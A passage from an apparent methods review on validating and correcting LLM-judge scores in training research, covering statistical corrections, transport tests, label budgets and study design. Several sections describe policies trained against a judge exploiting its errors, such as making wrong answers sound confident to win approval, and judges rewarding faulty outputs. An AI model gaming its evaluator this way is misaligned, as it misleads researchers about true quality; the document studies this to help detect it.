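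The test also works badly when many people each rate a few items, as in most crowdsourced preference data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only 10 pairs each, too few to test the judge against any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing panels instead of individuals. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if this replacement raises the panel's disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the samples.

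The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompt. One image dataset also had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on that dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

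Passing the test means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, although it reached 0.28 in MultiPref, a set of preferences between text answers.

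Both tests use human agreement as the standard, so they cannot reliably detect mistakes that the judge and the raters share. They also pool all the answers, so a judge can pass overall while favouring one arm. Researchers could run the test on each arm separately. With two arms, 100 items per arm and three raters per item, this would take about 600 human labels. Even then, the judge could be slightly too lenient on one arm and slightly too strict on the other and still pass on both.

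## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

Researchers can use human labels to correct a judge's scores as well as to decide whether to trust the judge. With a few hundred labeled answers, they can measure the judge's errors and adjust for them when estimating the share of good answers from thousands of its verdicts. The estimate can only be as good as the labels, which also contain mistakes.

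### Working backwards from the acceptance rate

One correction comes from medicine. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the share of people with a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their method to LLM judges. It starts from the acceptance-rate formula, p = q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR. Collecting the terms in q gives p − FPR = q·(TPR − FPR), so

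q = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Researchers get p by running the judge on many answers. To get TPR and FPR, they have people label a smaller set, then calculate the fraction of good answers and the fraction of bad answers that the judge accepted. In the invented two-arm example, the judge accepts 62% of the baseline's answers, including 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The formula gives (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60, which is the baseline's true share of good answers.

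The denominator, TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's J, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the measurements. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − q)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + q²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here N is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the labels.

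Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the votes to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to check the corrected win rates of six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish two training methods whose win rates differ by a few points.

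One could estimate q directly from the same labels, without a judge. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than this direct one. Even with unlimited judge calls, the correction reduces variance only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time (J above 0.71). A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true share of good answers is between about 17% and 83%.

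### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a simpler correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small set of measurements with many predictions from any machine-learning system. Applied to a judge, it takes the average verdict on the unlabelled answers and adds the average error on the labelled ones:

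estimate = average verdict + average of (label − verdict)

Judge verdicts and human labels are 1 for an answer rated good and 0 for one rated bad. In the example, the judge's average verdict on the new method's answers is 0.6975. The judge wrongly accepts 20.25% of all these answers and wrongly rejects 5.5%, so the label minus the verdict averages −0.1475. Adding this to the average verdict gives 0.55, the true share of good answers.

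PPI needs no assumption about why the judge errs. It does need the labelled answers to be a random sample from the arm it is correcting. Its variance is

Var(verdict)/N + Var(label − verdict)/n

where n is the number of labelled answers. If the judge is poor, the second term can be larger than the variance from using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying every verdict in the formula by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Any λ fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, and the best λ never does worse than the labels alone.

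The table applies these formulas to the example. Each arm has 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels and 5,000 others that only the judge scored. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, calculated by treating the two arms as independent.

| Method | Baseline | New method | Gap between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
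| PPI | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than the human labels alone on both arms, and much worse on the new method, where J is only 0.45. PPI++ does best, but its standard error for the gap is 4 points and the true gap is 5. It would correctly put the baseline ahead about nine times in ten, but the difference usually wouldn't be statistically significant. The raw judge scores have a standard error of less than one point, but they put the wrong arm almost eight points ahead.

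When both arms answer the same prompts, researchers can get a better estimate by labelling both answers to a prompt and directly correcting the difference between their judge scores, because some of the judge's errors are likely to cancel.

### Labels from one arm cannot fix the order

Labeling only the baseline's answers and reusing the judge error rates measured on them for every new method can make the comparison worse, as it does in the example. With the baseline's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the new method's share of good answers is (0.6975 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 0.71, but the true share is 0.55. The correction increases the new method's lead from 7.75 points in the judge's raw scores to 11.

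The algebra shows why. If both arms use the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one corrected estimate from the other gives

q(new) − q(baseline) = [p(new) − p(baseline)] / J

Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates divides the judge's raw gap by J, so it can't reverse the order when J is positive. PPI with a shared correction can't reverse it either, because it adds the same number to both arms and leaves the raw gap unchanged. With the new method's own error rates, Rogan–Gladen gives that method a score of (0.6975 − 0.45) / 0.45 = 0.55, and the baseline is ahead again.

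Fiedler tested these corrections on the biology questions where two judges had wrongly ranked Qwen 2.5 7B above Gemma 3 12B. The table gives each estimate of Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates. The true lead was 4.8 points.

| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −21.8 (−34 to −12) |
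| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |

Sharing error rates roughly doubled or tripled the mistake. This is consistent with the algebra, because Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and 12.7 divided by 0.38 is about 33. On Gemma 3's answers, Mistral Large's J was only 0.09, so measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use.

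PPI++ ranked the models correctly with both judges but estimated the lead at about three times its true size. When J is near zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers. The two judges led to nearly the same overestimate, so the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma 3.

A comparison of the same two models on maths questions was less extreme but in one way more worrying, because assuming shared error rates gave a misleading result even though the difference in J between the models was small enough to be noise. J was between 0.40 and 0.67. Gemma 3 was 0.3 points more accurate, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put it less than a point behind, with intervals that included the true gap.

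Fiedler treats a low J or a large difference in J between arms as a warning, but sets no minimum for J. The safest combination in these tests was PPI++ with separate labels and a judge whose J was at least moderate on both arms. When J is low, switching to another correction doesn't solve the problem, so the paper has to make a weaker claim.

### A consistent judge can still favour one arm

Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan–Gladen partly because, unlike PPI, it remains correct when the labelled set and the test set contain different shares of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. This matters when researchers have an old set of labels and no budget for a new one. Reusing the old labels this way assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good.

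That assumption can fail even if the judge applies the same standard to both arms. Suppose the judge accepts 15% of bad answers that sound hesitant and 65% of bad answers that sound confident. If 10% of the baseline's bad answers sound confident, the judge's false-positive rate on the baseline is 20%. If the new method makes 60% of its bad answers sound confident, the judge's false-positive rate on the new method is 45%. These are the rates in the two-arm example.

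*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves a general formula for the error that arises when researchers take a judge's accuracy measured on one system and apply it to another. The error equals the covariance between how much more common each kind of answer is in the new system and how accurately the judge scores that kind. A new method therefore gains an unfair advantage when it shifts its bad answers towards kinds the judge often misses.

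Taking a majority vote over repeated judge verdicts does not reliably help. If the verdicts are independent, a majority of three accepts 6% of the hesitant bad answers and 72% of the confident ones. The false-positive rates become 13% and 46%, so the difference between the arms grows from 25 points to 33.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a similar split. This works if researchers know which features matter, but they usually don't after training against a judge. In the maths study where a judge's own verdicts trained the policy, the judge at first accepted 65% of the wrong answers and, by the reported figures, nearly all the right ones. Correcting the trained policy's 92% pass rate with those initial error rates would give an accuracy of about 77%, but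 the true accuracy was near 20%.

### Transport and its test

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn transport into something researchers can test. They first learn a function f from labelled answers by one policy. It takes the judge's score S, and optionally other features X such as the answer's length, and predicts the reference score Y. They then apply f to another policy's answers. The correction transports to that policy if its average error there is zero:

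E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0, averaged over the new policy's answers

The residual is the difference Y − f(S, X). Researchers estimate the average of Y with the average of f, which is easier to compute, so the mean residual equals the error in their estimate. To test for this error, they collect human labels for a random sample of the new policy's answers and check whether the mean residual differs significantly from zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

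In the two-arm example, 87% of the baseline answers that the judge accepts are good, as are 16% of those it rejects. Using these figures as f gives the new method an estimated score of 0.66. Its true score is 0.55, so the mean residual is −0.11. With 200 labels from the new method, the standard error would be about 0.03, and the test would very probably detect the problem.

The example is also a case of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a measurement used in place of one that is harder to obtain, as the judge's score is here. The paradox is that a change can raise the surrogate and lower the real outcome, even though the two are positively correlated. In both arms, the answers the judge accepts are good much more often than those it rejects, but the new method raises the acceptance rate and lowers the share of good answers.

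Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A policy can pass even if f overrates one kind of answer and underrates another, because the errors can cancel in the average. Small shifts are also hard to detect. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.02, so a policy with a shift of 0.02 or 0.03 would usually pass.

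### Causal Judge Evaluation in practice

Landesberg and Narayan tried their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base policy from which they learned f
- the same model and prompt with another random seed
- the same model with different system instructions
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy told to give deliberately confusing, low-quality answers

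GPT-5 scored every answer as the reference standard. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much.

With 5% of the base policy's answers labelled, or about 250, the method put 99% of the pairs of policies in the right order. Averaged over all the sample sizes and labelling budgets tested, it was right 94% of the time. The raw judge was already right 91% of the time, and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy, which is easy to place last. Most of the improvement came from including answer length in f. Without it, the average was 92%.

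The correction made a much larger difference to the confidence intervals. Landesberg and Narayan repeated the evaluation with 50 random seeds, and the usual 95% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value, because the scores were systematically off and the intervals accounted only for the choice of prompts. After they corrected the scores and included the uncertainty in f, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. These figures exclude the deliberately bad policy.

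Three of the four new policies passed the transport test. The deliberately bad one failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means f overrated its answers by an average of 31 points out of 100. The base policy probably gave few answers that bad, so there was little data for fitting f to them. The ranking was still right, with the bad policy last, but that policy's corrected score was much too high. Under the method, researchers report no score for a policy that fails the test until they have labelled more of its answers.

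Self-preference can make transport fail. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, and the mean residual was −0.065, again significantly different from zero.

These experiments don't establish that the method works for the comparisons that matter most in training research. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so an interval counted as correct if it contained GPT-5's average score, and the correction would not remove any preference that GPT-5 shares with GPT-4.1-nano. Also, none of the five policies was trained against the judge. Such training favours bad answers that the judge scores highly, whereas a deliberately confusing answer is easy to recognise as bad.

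Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their method's intervals were ±1.5 points, compared with about ±13.5 for Rogan–Gladen, partly because f uses the judge's graded score while Rogan–Gladen reduces it to a yes or no. But when the share of wins was 30% or 70% in the labelled set and about 51% in the test set, their method was off by 14 points and Rogan–Gladen by less than one.

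### Calibrating the margin between two answers

A win rate depends only on comparisons between answers, so researchers can also calibrate the difference between two scores. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) subtracts one answer's judge score from the other's to get a margin D, then uses labelled pairs to fit a curve, such as σ(βD), that converts the margin into a probability of winning. Averaging these probabilities over all prompts gives an estimated win rate.

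Sood tested the idea on a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data. The judge gave 61% of the labelled base answers the same score, 0.85, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. On 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge tied 47% and picked the better answer in 22 of the other 26, but 18 of those 22 were comparisons with the deliberately bad policy. When the policies were close, the judge tied on 21 of 29 pairs and was right on only four of the other eight. Sood acknowledges that calibrated margins do not remove judge bias and still depend on transport.

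### How many labels a judge can save

If each arm needs its own labels, the remaining question is how many of them the judge can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit. Their main result concerns yes-or-no labels and verdicts, with a random sample of labelled answers and any number of extra verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between the labels and the verdicts. No unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

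1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance any such method can have, so a cleverer formula can't do better under these conditions.

They then consider a judge that agrees with the reference standard on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right. In that case ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels a study needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

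For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the reference standard on 90 of them but identifies none of the wrong answers. A more useful judge with the same 90% agreement might reject 20 answers, including all 10 wrong ones. Although half of its rejections are mistakes, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels used with this judge are worth about 180 without it. If a judge's agreement only equals the model's accuracy, as it does here, the best possible gain approaches a factor of two as that accuracy approaches 100%.

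The condition rarely holds when the win rate is near 50%, because any judge better than chance agrees with people more than half the time. But the correlation formula still applies. If people prefer each arm half the time and a judge matches them on 85% of wins and 85% of losses, ρ is 0.7 and the labels are worth 1.96 times their number. Dorner and colleagues found that when GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers, the best possible gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU the best possible gain was often much lower, and with yes-or-no verdicts it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

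Without correction, a judge that agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers can still overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it is certain to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart.

The fourteenfold cost saving that Landesberg and Narayan report is consistent with this limit. They compare their cost with the cost of having GPT-5 score every answer, and they use labels from one policy to correct the scores of all five. Reusing the labels this way depends on the correction transporting to the other four policies, and testing that requires new labels from every policy.

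A better judge can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to PPI with graded judge scores, and show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model could make a set of human labels as useful as one up to four times as large. Such a judge is most plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when researchers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Choosing which answers to label may also help. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reduced the average error in estimates of a judge's agreement with people by 18.7% this way, although they did not use the labels to correct the judge's scores.

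## How to design a study whose judge can support its claim

How much evidence a study needs beyond its judge's scores depends on its claim. In this table, A is the baseline and B is the new method.

| Claim | What the study has to show | What a judge score alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This judge prefers B's answers | A lead larger than chance, with one named version of the judge comparing each pair in both orders | Whether people, or even another judge, would agree |
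| People prefer B's answers | Blind votes by people like the intended users on random answers from both arms, or judge scores corrected with such votes | Whether the judge is more lenient towards B |
| B is more accurate | Answer keys or expert fact-checks for both arms | Whether B's wrong answers have become more convincing |
| The method helps in general | The same advantage across several training runs, base models and kinds of task, with equal tuning for A | Whether the method caused the lead, and whether it would appear again |

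People can prefer the less accurate of two models, so a paper that claims usefulness has to explain which of the two middle rows matters to its users, or show both.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has changed the DPO formula and thinks the new version trains assistants to better explain official letters, such as tax notices, to the people who receive them. The baseline is plain DPO.

The team first writes down its target, a useful answer that tells readers what they have to do and by when, in words they can follow. An answer key can check the action and the deadline, and people who receive such letters can vote on the rest. The key gives the team one result that doesn't depend on a judge. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting web content cited by AI search tools, also recommends having such a result. The team then decides that winning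 55% of the votes is the smallest gain that matters, because anything less would not justify retraining the assistant.

Next, the team gives each judge one job. One labels the preference pairs, and another chooses the settings and checkpoints. A third, from a different model family, scores the answers only after both arms are final, in random order and without the methods' names. Its errors may still overlap with those of the other two, so the team uses it as a check and relies on votes for the main result.

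Both arms start from the same SFT model, train on the same pairs and get the same 16 combinations of settings. If the new method writes longer answers, the team adds a third arm, the baseline with an instruction to match the new method's average length. If that arm does as well as the new method in the votes, the gain came from length, and a one-line instruction would have produced it.

The team saves eight checkpoints per run and selects one using the second judge's scores and a rule chosen beforehand. The third judge scores all eight only after that selection. The team then plots the third judge's scores against KL divergence. If both arms follow the same curve, the new method may just have stopped at a better point on it. If the second judge's scores keep rising while the third judge's fall, the run has probably passed its peak.

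### Labels, controls and reading

Raters compare two answers to the same letter without seeing the methods' names or any judge's verdict. Hiding the verdicts matters because people who see a model's verdict tend to go along with it, even when it is wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers who study search systems, calls this the rubber-stamp effect and suggests planting errors to test whether raters are still paying attention.

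*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis tasks, includes a good example of a blind audit. Annotators checked 225 answers that the judge had accepted and 225 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They found that 22 of the accepted answers were wrong and 9 of the rejected answers were correct.

A team that samples this way has to weight the results by how often the judge accepts each arm's answers before calculating a false-positive rate, because half of the sample consists of rejected answers by design. In the unweighted counts, the judge accepted 22 of the 238 wrong answers, or 9%. If a judge accepted 80% of all answers and made mistakes in the same proportions within each half, its false-positive rate would be 29%.

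The labels also have to cover both arms, because a judge's agreement with people can vary between groups of answers. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity norms, three people labelled 200 responses to each of five styles of prompt. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority 90.8% of the time overall, but least often on covert prompts, where people also agreed least with one another. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each other 96.3% of the time, more often than either matched people on the labelled responses, so agreement between the two judges would have been a poor substitute for human labels.

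If a study combines several verdicts into one result, raters should check the combined result. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that most of the individual verdicts could be correct even if the way the study combines them is not.

A random sample may contain few of the answers that the training judge overrates most, so the team also labels the 100 answers from each arm that this judge scored highest. It leaves these labels out of the win rate because the answers were not chosen at random. If people rate these answers no better than typical ones, the highest scores come mostly from the judge's errors.

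The team also tests the third judge on deliberately damaged answers. Some are empty, some ignore the letter, and some are good answers with only the deadline changed. The team sets a pass mark in advance, such as requiring the judge to choose the correct deadline over the wrong one at least 95% of the time in each arm. It leaves the damaged answers out of any agreement statistic because including them would inflate the result.

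Someone on the team also has to read the outputs. If 100 random answers from one arm contain no example of a particular fault, the fault's true rate in that arm is probably below 3%. The judge's explanations are worth reading too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an audit of evaluation tools, describes a case in which a judge identified the faulty line in a program, described what it did, and cited it as the reason for a perfect score. The answer key also needs checking. The same audit checked fifteen quantitative claims in its own grading criteria against their sources and found errors in five.

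### How many comparisons and training runs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference that matters, at a 5% significance level. To tell a 55% win rate from 50%, the team needs

n = [1.96·√(0.50·0.50) + 0.84·√(0.55·0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A 60% win rate needs only about 190 comparisons, while a 52% win rate needs about 4,900. If raters call a fifth of the pairs a tie and the team leaves ties out, it needs about 980 prompts to get 780 usable votes.

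These numbers are enough to tell whether one trained model beats another, but a claim about the method must also account for variation between training runs.

Suppose the two methods are equally good on average, but the true win rate varies from one pair of trained models to the next with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A team that trains one pair and collects 780 votes will find a significant difference almost a third of the time, instead of 5% of the time. Collecting more votes raises this rate, because the team measures the chance difference between those two models more precisely.

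To avoid this, the team treats each pair of training runs as one observation. It trains both arms with several seeds, calculates a win rate for each pair of runs, and applies a t-test to those win rates. With the same 3-point spread, dividing 780 votes among five pairs gives only about a 40% chance of detecting a true average win rate of 55%. Ten pairs with 160 votes each, all on different prompts, raise the chance to about 80%. Ten pairs require training 20 models, so it helps to estimate the real spread from a few early runs first.

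### What the labels cost

The main comparison needs 1,600 votes. The team adds 400 repeat votes to measure how often raters agree, 200 labels for the highest-scoring answers, and 200 planted pairs to check the raters' attention. If each judgment takes four minutes, all 2,400 take 160 hours. Excluding recruitment, that costs $3,200 with raters at $20 an hour, or $16,000 with tax advisers at $100 an hour.

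If the third judge's verdicts correlate with the votes at 0.7, combining the two with PPI++ could roughly halve the 1,600 votes needed. But it wouldn't reduce the variation between training runs.

Before collecting votes, the team publishes the results that would make it withdraw or narrow its claim:

- If the ten win rates do not average significantly above 50%, it will not claim that people prefer the new method.
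- If the confidence interval lies entirely below 55%, it will describe the gain as too small to matter.
- If the new method gives the right action and deadline less often than the baseline, it will not call the method more useful, whatever the votes show.
- If the baseline with longer answers does equally well, it will attribute the gain to length.

The third rule is strict, but readers of a tax notice can lose money if they miss the deadline.

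### What published guidance requires

Dietz and colleagues set three conditions for using LLM judgments in a search paper. First, researchers must have recently validated the judge against real users, and must use other metrics alongside it. Second, they must show that the judge has not influenced the system's development in ways that undermine the evaluation. This condition directly covers using the judge to train or select a system. Third, they must discuss, measure and address the judge's known biases.

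An experiment in the same paper shows why this condition is needed. It used the top 60 entries in a 2024 search competition, where people and an LLM judge called Umbrela had both rated the documents' relevance. At first, the two sets of ratings disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs. Reordering every system's results by Umbrela's ratings produced a real improvement, since scores based on the human ratings also rose, but it increased the disagreement to 18% of pairs. Among the top 20 systems, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was then 0.44, which implies disagreement on about 28% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's ratings, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ratings.

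*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The questions cover the intended users, the grading criteria, the judge's exact version and prompt, and the harm that wrong results could cause. Researchers also report whether they tested the judge for validity and reliability, and whether their test set included hard cases. The paper recommends starting with a small pilot and building tests around what the judge must not do, because this is often easier to define than good judging.

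The cards' 45 questions include one on whether the judge is used for data work, training or evaluation. A researcher who ticked both training and evaluation would reveal a possible conflict, but no question covers whether the model being scored was trained or selected against the same judge. A separate question calls for results that are not aggregated, which could prompt researchers to report error rates for each arm. Like the five-step validation protocol from June 2026, the cards can document a judge thoroughly and still miss differential error.

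*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for AI evaluations in general, based on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The framework follows an evaluation from design to publication, and researchers could disclose training against a judge under its "contamination, gaming & awareness" items. They don't have to fill in every field, and commitments made before a study starts belong in a separate preregistration.

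Reuel and colleagues also applied their framework to about 100,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, all the results came from a single party, so readers can rarely compare a developer's score with someone else's.

Of these three, only the search guidance makes independence from the judge a condition for using the judge's scores. A training paper could adopt that condition, use LLJ Cards to describe the judge, and preregister the withdrawal rules.

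### How two recent training papers checked their judges

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a judge works better when it can see a good reference answer. On five datasets with human labels, eleven open models agreed with the human preference 79.1% of the time with references and 73.7% without them. Llama and Qwen models then judged their own answers to produce preference pairs for DPO, using references from DeepSeek-V3.

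The final evaluation used different judges, GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on Arena-Hard. Llama scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval when trained with references and 67.5% when trained without them. On Arena-Hard, it scored 58.7% with references and 53.8% without. Shi and colleagues also searched the same range of settings for each method and compared the methods at their best settings.

This design is stronger than using one judge throughout, but the human labels support the training judge, while the main results depend on how the GPT-4 judges rated the trained models. With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, the advantage was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Both figures may be accurate, since the benchmarks have different prompts, but they give little idea of how large a difference people would notice. At the rates in the worked example, 780 votes comparing the two trained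 Llama models would have cost about $1,000.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to train the policy, choose the checkpoint and measure the main result. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, answered scientific questions, and the judge graded each answer with a rubric and the source passage. On new questions, the score rose from 26.1% before training to 71.7% after. Supervised fine-tuning on question–answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%.

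Seeing the source passage should make the judge harder to fool, and the new questions rule out simple memorisation of the training set. But these measures don't rule out judge exploitation, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge. They report a single training run and no measurements of the judge's agreement with people or other judges.

They also tested the policy on four benchmarks with exact answers, where it gained an average of 5.1 points. Most of that came from two sets of GPQA science questions, with gains of 8.7 and 8.1 points. These results are useful because they don't depend on the judge, but the two GPQA gains are not independent, since the smaller set is part of the larger one. The untrained model scored about 25% on both, the same as guessing among four options. The fine-tuned model was not included in these tests, so they can't show whether the gain came from the rubric reward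 or whether any training on scientific questions could have produced it. The paper has good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B prefers the trained model's answers and some evidence that the trained model is more accurate, but little evidence that the method helps in general.

### How often papers validate their judges

Yang and colleagues surveyed text-generation papers and found that 16% of all those from 2025 compared a judge with human evaluation, or about a third of those that used a judge. The cost of human labels explains only part of why the rest did not. Across the whole survey, 433 papers had both judge scores and human evaluations, but 179 of them did not report how well the two agreed. In 76% of those 179, the judge and the people had rated at least one quality in common, so the researchers could probably have measured agreement without collecting more labels.

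Some papers validate the judge only where validation is least needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reviews 33 papers. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, and eight did not check it at all. One paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with people only in English, where judges are probably most reliable. Validating a judge only on the baseline's answers is a similar mistake. Neither survey counts how many papers measured the judge's errors separately for each system, so the share of training papers with adequate validation is unknown and could be much lower than a third.

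### A cheaper version for small groups

Many academic groups cannot afford 20 training runs and 160 hours of labelling. If reviewers demanded them for every paper, they would exclude many useful ideas and leave research on training methods largely to companies. A fairer rule is to let groups run smaller studies and make smaller claims.

A small group can use the judge to discard weak ideas and save human labels for the final comparison. Dietz and colleagues describe a similar process at the design company Canva, which tests changes to its search system on synthetic data and rejects the bad ones before testing the rest with people.

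For the final comparison, the group trains one model per arm and collects 200 blind votes, which take about 13 hours at four minutes each. Colleagues can cast many of these votes. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* used the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models as raters. But authors may recognise their own method's style, so votes from people outside the project are more convincing. With 200 votes, the group has about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 55%.

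The group can also test the judge before relying on it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* recommends having the judge solve the tasks itself and scoring its solutions with checks it never sees. The scores predict where it is safe to use a judge that commits to its own answer before grading. In one case, a smaller judge solved a task that a frontier judge failed, and only the smaller judge resisted gaming. The test is easy to run for tasks with checkable answers, but it can't show whether a judge recognises a clear explanation or good advice.

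If the 200 votes favour the new model by a statistically significant margin, the group can write that its raters preferred this trained model to this baseline on these prompts. It can't yet attribute that preference to the method, because another pair of training runs might give a different result. If the vote is inconclusive or the group has no votes, it can report only which answers the judge prefers. Either way, it can publish both models' answers and any votes so that other groups can add raters and training runs later.
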